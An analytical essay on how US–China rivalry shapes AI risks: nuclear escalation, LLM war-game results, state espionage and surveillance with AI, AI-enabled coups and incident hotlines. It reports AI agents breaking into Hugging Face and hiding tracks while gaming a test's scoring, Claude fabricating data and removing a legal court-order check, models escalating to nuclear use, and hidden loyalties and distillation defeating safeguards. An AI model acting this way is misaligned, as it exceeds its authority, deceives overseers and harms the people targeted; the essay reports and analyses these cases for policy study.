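Speed matters because warnings are often wrong and take time to check. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. Staff had to assess each one before ruling it out. If leaders mistook one such alarm in 100,000 for a real attack, the chance of at least one mistake over 1,152 alarms would be about 1%. If faster weapons left so little time that the error rate rose to one in 10,000, the chance would be about 11%. AI could also help, because a warning system that prevented nine out of ten false alarms would bring the chance back down to about 1%.

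Hurried leaders may also accept a machine's advice without checking it, and an officer with ten minutes to decide would have trouble telling good advice from bad. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts at RAND workshops in 2017 worried that commanders might order strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had received false information. Rendall and colleagues add that adversaries can manipulate today's leading systems, and that AI may miss things people grasp intuitively, though they allow that it might also be more rational than a frightened official.

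AI could also lead each side to think that it is the stronger one, because its military value is hard to measure. Suppose a disputed territory is worth 100 to each side and a war would cost each of them 15. If one side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, it expects 55 from fighting. If the other puts its own chance at 65%, it expects 50. No division of the 100 can satisfy both. When two rivals value the prize equally, they have no acceptable settlement if

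(sum of their estimated chances of winning − 1) × value of the prize > combined cost of the war

Here the left side is 35 and the right side is 30. As with preventive war, even a small risk of a nuclear exchange would raise the costs enough to rule out fighting. Disputed estimates are therefore most dangerous when leaders believe they can keep the fighting limited.

Participants in the RAND workshops also worried that better analysis of sensor data could convince a country that its nuclear forces are vulnerable. A government that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to use them early or to rush to prepare them for launch. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* reports that during the Cuban missile crisis, a rushed alert at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana left a single crew physically able to launch missiles without authorisation.

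### Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike

James Fearon, in Perry World House's 2025 collection with RAND, doubts that AGI would undo nuclear deterrence. To do so, AGI would have to enable either a first strike that disarmed the enemy or a near-perfect defence against retaliation. A first strike would need to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time, and nobody could rehearse it. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons would destroy them all only about 37% of the time. Even at 99.9% for each weapon, at least one would survive nearly one time in ten. The attacker also couldn't be confident of these percentages, because they would come from untested simulations.

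The defender could make the task harder by using decoys, moving weapons at random, and disconnecting command systems from outside networks. If missile defences improved greatly, the defender could use underwater drones or smuggle small nuclear devices into the enemy's territory in advance. Some of these countermeasures would be frightening, and Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could bring new dangers.

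He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. By this reasoning, an American lead in AI would not guarantee that Beijing backed down over Taiwan.

Fearon is more open to the idea that AI could change a conventional battle. Better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But on balance he expects AI to favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves to take territory. Commanders who suspect an enemy has broken into their systems may also hesitate to start a complicated operation.

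These are good reasons not to race for a disarming weapon in peacetime, but they are less likely to restrain leaders who panic. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely, and sees more risk in an intense crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

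### Kreps's case for faster progress

Sarah Kreps thinks the long wait for AGI is the most dangerous period, but she expects AGI itself to help leaders avoid misreading each other. It could model how a rival would interpret a blockade, or trace the economic effects of sanctions, before leaders ordered either. Governments could keep their systems separate but agree on assumptions and testing procedures, so their forecasts of a crisis would start to converge.

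Her argument assumes that rivals can observe each other's progress through published test results, computing power and similar signs. She concedes that a state hoping for a temporary lead might prefer secrecy, and the collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure would make openness less likely. Better forecasts would also have to change what leaders do, and simulated crises give some reason to doubt that they would.

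### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) tested how five language models handle a crisis in the role of national leaders. In each run, one model controlled eight imaginary countries. All five models showed some tendency to escalate, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons.

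*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises the result by saying the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and change significantly with the scenario, as quoted in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

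Payne, of King's College London, ran longer games with three newer models, which their developers have since replaced. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, as leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. There were 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and told only the model whose action it had changed that this was an accident.

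At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with threats of strategic strikes or worse | Games reaching all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
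| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

(The wins leave out games in which a model played itself.)

GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and usually lost ground. In games with a deadline, it always used tactical nuclear weapons. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. Gemini deliberately chose it once.

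No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which ranged from alerts to strikes.

The models often described their opponents accurately but still predicted their next moves badly. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but it forecast only another threat, and all-out war followed. This casts doubt on Kreps's hope that better modelling of rivals will prevent miscalculation.

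Payne also suggests that a conflict can move faster when each side believes the other's threats, citing a game in which two copies of Claude believed each other and finished in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also believed each other, but they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The two pairs played different scenarios, so these games do not show how trust affects a conflict.

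### What simulations can tell us about governments

None of this predicts how Xi or Trump would behave. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several severe crises, but Payne's players used them in 20 of 21 games. He suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, or that eighty years is too short to show how strong human restraint is. The design of the games probably also contributed to the nuclear use. Every game had a winner, and in one scenario a player was told that "this opportunity may not come again".

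Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. His results are more relevant to the advice officials might get from them. A system that never recommends a concession could narrow the choices a president considers, even if a person makes the final decision. Testing also has to include time pressure, because GPT-5.2 would have looked safe if tested only in open-ended games.

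Advice may also depend on the language of the question. Payne ran all his games in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* tests whether cultural associations in another language, such as Japanese, can make a model more restrained. Earlier research that it cites found that models express different values in Arabic and English. If the same is true of military advice, American and Chinese officials could get different recommendations from the same system. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to decisions about proliferation and arms control. Since all three of Payne's models come from American companies, his games are weak evidence about the systems that Chinese officers would consult.

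### Escalation through smaller conflicts

A US–China war could also start with a conflict between other countries. In a proxy conflict, great powers back opposing sides without fighting each other directly. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* models the chance that such conflicts lead to a great-power war as

rate of smaller conflicts × share that draw in rival great powers × share of those that escalate × (1 − share that leaders defuse)

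An example with invented numbers shows why the last term matters so much. Suppose 30% of conflicts draw in rival powers, 10% of those escalate, and leaders defuse 95% of the escalating ones. Each conflict then has a 0.15% chance of causing a great-power war. If leaders defuse only 90%, the chance doubles to 0.3%.

AI could affect several of these terms. Cheap drones and shared surveillance make it easier for great powers to get involved. An autonomous weapon might attack a great power's forces by mistake, and faked videos could make it harder for leaders to work out what happened. The paper treats the South China Sea as the most acute case. Chinese pressure on Philippine vessels near Second Thomas Shoal could draw in the United States, which has a mutual defence treaty with the Philippines.

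The strongest counterargument is that dozens of proxy conflicts during the Cold War led to no direct war between the superpowers. That record is somewhat less reassuring than it looks, because if there were 40 such conflicts and each had a 5% chance of causing a superpower war, there would still have been about a one-in-eight chance of avoiding one. But proxies can also contain a conflict, because they let a great power pursue limited aims and deny involvement. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* concludes that AI is "somewhat likely" to raise the danger by this route, and that the increase may be small.

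### Two understandings on human control

The American and Chinese presidents have twice endorsed human control of military decisions. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both the White House announcement and China's official summary included this point. The commitment covered only a decision that neither government was likely to hand to a machine. It did not cover AI used for early warning or advice, where over-reliance is more likely.

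The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 sounds broader, but it is less clear that both governments described the same thing. The American version comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", as The Straits Times reported. He also said that no major operation should begin without a person involved. The first statement would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the last could allow a commander to approve an operation and let AI choose every target.

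The Chinese version does not mention weapons. Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Rediff (2026), which printed both accounts. At the White House in September, Xi had already called for AI to stay under human control, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). His words in Shenzhen are therefore weak evidence of a new military commitment. He may have agreed to more in private, but Beijing can later say it endorsed only a general principle.

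Neither government published definitions or a way to check compliance. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither has explained how the arrangement will work. Compliance would be hard to verify even with a detailed text, because an observer tracking a missile cannot tell whether an officer approved its launch. The word "major" also leaves out the small clashes from which a proxy conflict could escalate.

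The two governments could still build on the understanding. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account of the meeting promised an action plan for stable relations and more cooperation on AI. Formal international rules look less likely, because Trump rejected global AI regulation during the same trip, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. A promise about how leaders decide might be more useful, since a president could order a strike after five minutes with a faulty AI warning and still meet a requirement for human involvement. A promise not to act on such a warning without independent evidence would address that danger more directly, though it would be just as hard to check.

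## State misuse of AI under rivalry

Rules requiring human control of AI don't prevent harm that people choose to cause. Even in peacetime, governments can use AI to break into foreign computers, develop biological weapons or control their own citizens. People who prioritise calmer relations expect rivalry to make such misuse more common, because a frightened government will accept methods it would otherwise reject. The main historical test of that claim is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which expanded while relations with the United States were improving.

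### The Soviet programme and the 1972 ban

On 25 November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere, which the Soviet Union opposed until 1971. According to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, the text that Washington and Moscow negotiated left out the on-site inspections and the ban on research in the British draft. American officials had not expected Moscow to accept inspections, and the US negotiator called the result a "gentleman's agreement" (Cross, 2021).

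Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a month before the first SALT agreements. The Soviet Union was then starting a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation with thousands of researchers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in a comparison with present-day science, notes that most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, described colleagues who learned the real purpose only after promotion to an inner circle.

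In May 1990 the United States and Britain accused Moscow of breaking the treaty. Alibek took the drafted denial to Victor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who said he knew that "none of what is written here is true", according to a University of Maryland presentation (2019). After the Soviet collapse, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed and ordered it to end. The Atlantic Council notes that Russia still kept foreign inspectors out of key military sites, despite generous US funding. At least three of those sites are reportedly still closed to outsiders.

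This history suggests that calmer relations don't necessarily end misuse. 80,000 Hours argues that the search for military advantage kept Soviet leaders investing in biological weapons. These readings can both be true, because détente reduced tension while the two armed forces kept preparing to fight each other. But rivalry can't be the whole explanation, because the Soviet programme began in the 1920s, long before the Cold War, and the United States gave up its own biological weapons while the rivalry continued.

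Secrecy and the lack of inspections made cheating cheap. A government that cares only about its own advantage gains from a banned programme if

value of the programme > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose the programme is worth 10. Exposure costs 40 when relations are tense and 80 when they are calm, because a friendlier government has more trade and goodwill to lose. The expected cost of cheating is then:

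| Relations | No inspections (5% chance of exposure) | Inspections (20% chance of exposure) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 2 | 8 |
| Calm | 4 | 16 |

With these invented numbers, a state gains from cheating unless relations are calm and inspectors are at work. Without inspections, it would still gain even if calm also halved the value of the weapons to 5. Détente may therefore have failed in this case because nobody could catch the Soviet Union cheating. The lack of inspections also left Soviet leaders with no sure way to confirm that the Americans had stopped.

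### Biological research behind false identities

AI companies can now see some research that inspectors in the 1970s could not have seen. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity by what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have been used for either medicine or weapons. In one case, Anthropic's safeguards blocked help with a grant application for work that could have made a virus more dangerous. The application described the research as civilian, but a military institute was going to carry it out.

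The company withheld the countries' names and did not claim that the scientists intended harm. It called the cases evidence of serious dual-use research by states of concern, but said they don't show that an AI-assisted biological attack is imminent. The cases are weak evidence about rivalry, because the same experiments can help develop a vaccine.

The researchers' disguises are also weak evidence of their intent. Anthropic does not serve the countries in question, so any scientist there who wants to use Claude has to hide, whatever the purpose of the work.

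Refusals did not always end the work. The platform behind the blocked application regained access within days of a ban, and its developer set up a competitor's more permissive model to handle requests that Claude would refuse. Rivalry adds to this problem when Chinese laboratories distil American models, because the safeguards do not carry over. In Anthropic's own experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous biology even when the exchanges used to train it contained little about the subject.

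### Espionage with AI agents

States hacked each other long before language models existed, and they spy on friends as well as enemies. AI lets a small team do more. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

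These agents worked for people who chose the targets, unlike the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face without instructions. The operators claimed to be testing defences for legitimate security firms, and gave Claude small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It typically worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes deciding whether to go further.

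If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic did not explain how it had identified the hackers, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the company's findings but objected to "accusations made without evidence". Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on the word of a company that competes with Chinese laboratories. Anthropic's account of how the attack worked is useful even if the attribution is wrong, since other attackers can use the same method.

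Anthropic reported that by September 2026 every class of attacker it had investigated was using similar methods, including criminals and lone hackers. A skilled attack is therefore no longer a sign that a state is behind it. One operator, whose methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in makers of military drones. War evidently shaped that choice of targets, but the same operator also stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government.

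A 2025 US intelligence assessment said that China could compromise American infrastructure through cyberattacks and wanted to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030. Beijing replied that it had "no intention to surpass or replace anyone", according to Global Times' *US is making excuses for maintaining own hegemony, says FM*. In September 2026 the FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese developers of copying American models "likely with Chinese government awareness", as AP's *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026) reported. The agencies were accusing Beijing of tolerating what companies do, a lesser charge than using AI for attacks itself.

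China makes similar accusations. Xinhua's *China rejects US groundless accusations on cyberattack* (2025) reports that in December 2024 China's cybersecurity agency published two cases of attacks on Chinese technology companies and blamed them on American intelligence. It does not say that the attackers used AI. There is much less public evidence about how American agencies use AI for hacking, but this doesn't show that they refrain from it. Anthropic's threat reports cover customers who break its rules, so an agency using a model with the company's permission would not appear in them.

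In April 2025 American media reported that, at a meeting the previous December, Chinese officials had linked cyberattacks on American infrastructure to US military support for Taiwan. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called this "complete disinformation" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report* (2025). The question put to the ministry also mentioned American officials' plans for more aggressive cyber strikes on China.

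If this account is accurate, calmer relations over Taiwan should reduce this kind of attack, because hidden access to a rival's power grid is useful mainly to a government that thinks it may need to threaten or attack that rival. They would probably reduce ordinary spying less, since a stolen design is valuable whether or not two countries expect to fight.

### Surveillance at home

The surveillance cases in Anthropic's 2026 findings have less to do with great-power relations. A Chinese municipal cyber police unit used Claude to track online discontent and write daily reports. In a related case, the model refused one request but, after further prompting, produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". A Chinese state security bureau wrote a manual for its staff on using AI to monitor dissidents abroad. One religious affairs unit had reduced several teams of analysts to a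 single office that produced thousands of investigations a month.

Iranian units used Claude to build surveillance software, and one organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year. In Mali, a single customer, probably a consultant, used Claude to build a system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records it uses. At the customer's request, Claude removed the court-order check from the part of the system that compiles files on individuals.

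Mali is not competing for AI dominance, and nearly all the state-aligned operators targeted groups that their governments had long persecuted. This supports the view that governments spy on their citizens mainly to stay in power, and that AI makes this surveillance cheaper. Better relations between Washington and Beijing would give a Chinese police bureau little reason to stop spying on Chinese citizens.

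Rivalry may affect how officials justify surveillance. The Chinese state security bureau's daily reports called major human rights organisations hostile forces and treated Uyghur advocacy as close to terrorism. When relations are bad, officials can more easily portray a domestic critic as the agent of a foreign enemy. Democracies can expand surveillance too. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* cites findings from 2018 that AI surveillance had grown immensely in the United States as well as in China.

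### How a foreign threat can concentrate power

A more extreme danger is that a few people use AI to take over a government. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this could happen even in an established democracy. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Leaders could replace these soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leaders, or have developers build a secret loyalty into AI systems that ordinary tests would miss. A small group might also get sole access to systems with superhuman skill in hacking, strategy or weapons design.

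Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is over 99%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that chance falls to about 23%. If the leaders can also choose especially loyal people, each with only a 2.5% chance of exposing the plot, it falls to about 12%.

Treating AI as a national-security matter could help such a plot even if nobody intends it to. When officials describe AI as a weapon in a struggle with China, they have a reason to classify what the best systems can do, so fewer people can notice a hidden loyalty in those systems. Emergency powers let a president act before the legislature has debated what to do. Officials can also exclude journalists, courts and independent evaluators on the grounds that a foreign spy might learn something.

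Some of this secrecy is useful because it protects laboratories from theft, but security measures that keep out Chinese spies can also keep out American inspectors. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI companies would be a useful check only if they could report a problem to someone other than the officials responsible for it. The Soviet bioweapons program Biopreparat shows the danger, since secrecy hid its purpose from most of its own staff as well as from foreign governments.

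A single national project would make exclusive access more likely. The "Manhattan Project-like program" that the congressional commission on China recommended in 2024 could put the strongest systems under one chain of command, whereas it is harder for any one group to control all of these systems when they belong to several competing companies. Davidson and his colleagues recommend testing systems for hidden loyalties, sharing access among several institutions, and having governments buy from more than one supplier. Wartime levels of secrecy make all three measures harder to carry out.

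Nobody has yet carried out a coup with AI, so this part of the case is a forecast. The Malian system supports the claim that a very small team can now build what once took a large and possibly reluctant staff, but not the claim that rivalry makes leaders want more power. An ambitious leader can invent a foreign threat, though people are more likely to believe a real one.

### Whether rivals expose each other's abuses

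Competition can also restrain governments, because rivals look for each other's abuses and have strong reasons to publicize them. The United States and Britain confronted Moscow over its biological weapons while Soviet officials still denied having them. American companies publish details of Chinese and Russian hacking, and China's cybersecurity agency publishes details of American hacking.

Commercial competition has also exposed abuses, sometimes by accident. Anthropic says that the Chinese company DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude. As a result, Anthropic learned that engineers working for a Chinese police bureau were building a tool to compare people's movements with police records.

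However, governments can easily dismiss a rival's accusations. After Amodei warned in September 2026 about a Chinese lead in AI, Beijing condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). An accusation from a hostile country also does less damage when there is little goodwill left to lose. In the earlier example, suppose that spying between enemies raises the chance of exposure from 5% to 15%. If exposure means a loss of 40, the expected loss from cheating rises from 2 to 6, which is still less than the banned programme's value of 10.

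AI companies can also expose misuse when no national rival is involved. Anthropic linked a covert influence campaign to officials of the United Arab Emirates, an American partner, and reported on a surveillance firm that appears to be Israeli-Singaporean. It could do this because it had the users' records and its own rules to enforce. Companies can't see how governments use models that run on the governments' own computers. Mali's surveillance platform already uses local models, so it kept running after the customer's account was banned.

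## Warning channels and wrongly attributed AI incidents

When one government accuses another of hacking, it usually assumes that a person gave the order. That assumption became less reliable in 2026, when AI agents entered outside computer systems that nobody had told them to enter. If an American company's agents got into a Chinese power company's network, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States and might have only hours to decide what it meant.

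Misattribution means blaming an incident on the wrong party or mistaking an accident for a deliberate act. A direct line between the US and Chinese governments could make misattribution less likely if the government receiving a warning believes it.

### How an accident can look like an attack

Investigators can trace an intrusion to particular computers more easily than to the people responsible. An agent may work from rented servers in a third country, and anyone can run a Chinese model with published weights. Agents may also hide their tracks, and VOA notes that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model used false identities to contact real people in 2026. Its targets could easily have taken it for a human spy.

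Even investigators who identify the right laboratory may misjudge its intent. An intruder exploring a network could be stealing data, preparing sabotage or doing something with no political purpose. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents at Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how their test was being scored, which few victims would guess. Tsinghua CISS, a university security research centre in Beijing, warns that governments which already distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

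It may also be unclear whether a laboratory's government has any control over the agents. Washington might not know about them, or might know but be unable to stop them. Beijing could find this hard to believe of a leading American company, just as Washington suspects Beijing of knowing when Chinese developers copy American models. Threats can restrain a government that ordered an attack, but they have no effect on agents that nobody commands, which the two governments would do better to shut down together.

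Governments could also make the opposite mistake and excuse a deliberate attack as an accident. People can direct an agent and still leave most of the work to it, as the GTG-1002 hackers apparently did. A planned attack and one by a runaway agent may therefore leave similar traces. A state caught hacking could claim that its agents had escaped its control, and each genuine accident makes that excuse more believable.

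### How long disclosure took in 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably carried it out until four days later, on 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident. OpenAI and outside investigators published detailed reports on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

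Suppose the victim had been a Chinese power company, and Chinese officials had telephoned the White House on 17 July. American officials would have asked their intelligence agencies, found nothing and sincerely denied involvement. Three days later they would have had to retract the denial. Chinese officials would have concluded that the US government either had lied or did not know what its own companies were doing. They would have had less reason to believe the next denial.

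The Australian case took longer to become public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a model entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia announced the breach after the news about Hugging Face, and it was public by 26 September, so the delay was probably two to four months. AP reported in September that OpenAI had also disclosed summer incidents in which its agents probed US government websites. The public probably learned of these incidents weeks or months after they happened.

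Governments may have heard about some of these incidents before the public did. These were still fairly easy cases, because Australia is an American ally, Hugging Face was a company with no reason to suspect an act of war, and OpenAI was under heavy pressure to investigate. In a crisis over Taiwan, a military staff that found foreign agents in its systems would not wait four days for an explanation.

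### How much a warning can change

Some invented numbers show what a warning might achieve. Beijing finds agents from an American laboratory inside a sensitive Chinese system. It gives a 60% chance to a deliberate attack if relations are tense and 20% if they are calm. Washington then sends a message that the intrusion was an accident. A guilty government might send the same message, so Beijing has to ask how many times likelier the message is after an accident than after an attack. If that ratio is R, then

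odds of an attack after the warning = odds before the warning / R

When relations are tense, the odds before the warning are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. If R is 10, they fall to 0.15, which is a probability of 13%. The same calculation gives the other figures:

| Relations | No warning | Warning twice as likely after an accident | Warning ten times as likely after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 60% | 43% | 13% |
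| Calm | 20% | 11% | 2% |

Suppose Beijing would lose 10 by retaliating for an accident and 20 by leaving a real attack unanswered. It should then retaliate if it thinks the probability that the incident was an attack is above one-third. When relations are calm, it holds back even without a warning. When they are tense, R has to be above 3 to change its decision, so it retaliates despite the weaker warning and holds back only after the stronger one.

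A credible warning could therefore partly make up for bad relations. Suspicion is lower after a credible warning in a tense period (13%) than without a warning in a calm one (20%). But R probably depends on relations too, because a government that expects the worst of its rival also expects it to lie. Realistically, suspicion after a warning may be 43% in a tense period and 2% in a calm one.

R depends largely on how often an attacker would claim an accident. If Washington reported every accident but also claimed an accident after half of its attacks, R would be only 2, no matter how good the telephone line was. Washington can raise R by doing things that an attacker would avoid, such as naming the company and the model, handing over records that Chinese engineers can check against their own, and having the company shut the agents down while Beijing watches. An attacker who did all this would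 lose the access it had gained.

A reliable line also makes an attack seem more likely when no message arrives. Suppose Beijing believes that Washington reports 90% of accidents and falsely reports an accident after 9% of attacks, so that R is 10. If Beijing hears nothing, its estimate of the probability of an attack rises from 60% to 93% when relations are tense, and from 20% to 69% when they are calm. Yet Washington could not have sent an accurate message about an incident like the one at Hugging Face for the first week, because OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. Beijing could mistake such a delay for a sign of an attack because the line normally works well.

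The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing on a holding message saying only that officials are checking with their companies. They could also agree in advance that silence in the first few days proves little. Both measures would help an attacker stall, but probably not by much, since an attacker can already deny everything.

### What earlier lines achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, because messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The line opened that August. It carried text instead of speech, which gave translators time and both leaders an exact record. During the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel called a case of mistaken identity. President Johnson used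 the line to tell Moscow why American aircraft were flying towards the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, one in each capital, which opened in 1988. Their staff work around the clock, mostly exchanging routine notices such as advance word of missile launches. This routine is useful because people who handle such notices regularly know what a normal one looks like and whom to tell about an odd one. In 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia stopped most of its notifications under the New START arms control treaty but said it would still give notice of ballistic missile launches. This suggests that a narrow exchange can survive very bad relations when both sides find it useful.

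A warning also has to reach the right people. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a research rocket launched from Norway and feared it might be an American missile. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before they established that the rocket was harmless.

In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the use of their nuclear risk reduction centres to cyber incidents. The Obama administration used them on 31 October 2016 to warn Moscow about interference in the American presidential election. Russia denied responsibility. American officials saw no attack on the vote count on election day, but nobody outside Moscow can tell whether the warning was the reason. The message was also an accusation, so the episode is weak evidence of how a rival would respond if a state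 admitted to an accident.

Communication between Washington and Beijing has a poorer record. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. American officials tried for hours to reach anyone in Beijing who would speak to them, and China held the plane's 24 crew members for 11 days. In 2008 the two armed forces agreed to set up a direct telephone link. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled several sets of military talks. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. High-level military contacts resumed only after Biden and Xi met that November.

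Better equipment would not have prevented these failures. In 2022 and 2023 Beijing refused contact to show its anger, and in 2001 Chinese officials may have lacked the authority to talk before their leaders decided what to say. Chinese officials have also objected that hotlines make American patrols near China's coast safer and so encourage more of them. This objection is weaker for AI accidents, because Beijing has nothing to gain from staying ignorant about AI agents in its own systems. It could still argue that a hotline lets American laboratories keep running careless experiments.

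In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue based partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. The maritime talks are a mixed precedent. China cancelled them in August 2022 and did not return until 2024, but they survived the interruption, unlike the first official talks on AI.

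Those first talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a senior National Security Council official and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side. The channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks while incidents multiplied.

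### The September agreement

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The first session took place in the United States in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. At the summit a few days later, the two governments named the talks and added the incident channel.

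The US and Chinese governments each published a very short text about their dialogue on AI. The White House fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November 2026". The text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". Each text has only one sentence on the agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel, which is for SI incidents in the American version and AI incidents in the Chinese one.

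The difference in names should do little harm as long as Washington uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But an official who took the term literally might decide that an ordinary AI agent was not advanced enough to report. Both texts also leave out a lot, which is a more serious problem. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what kind of notice each side would give.

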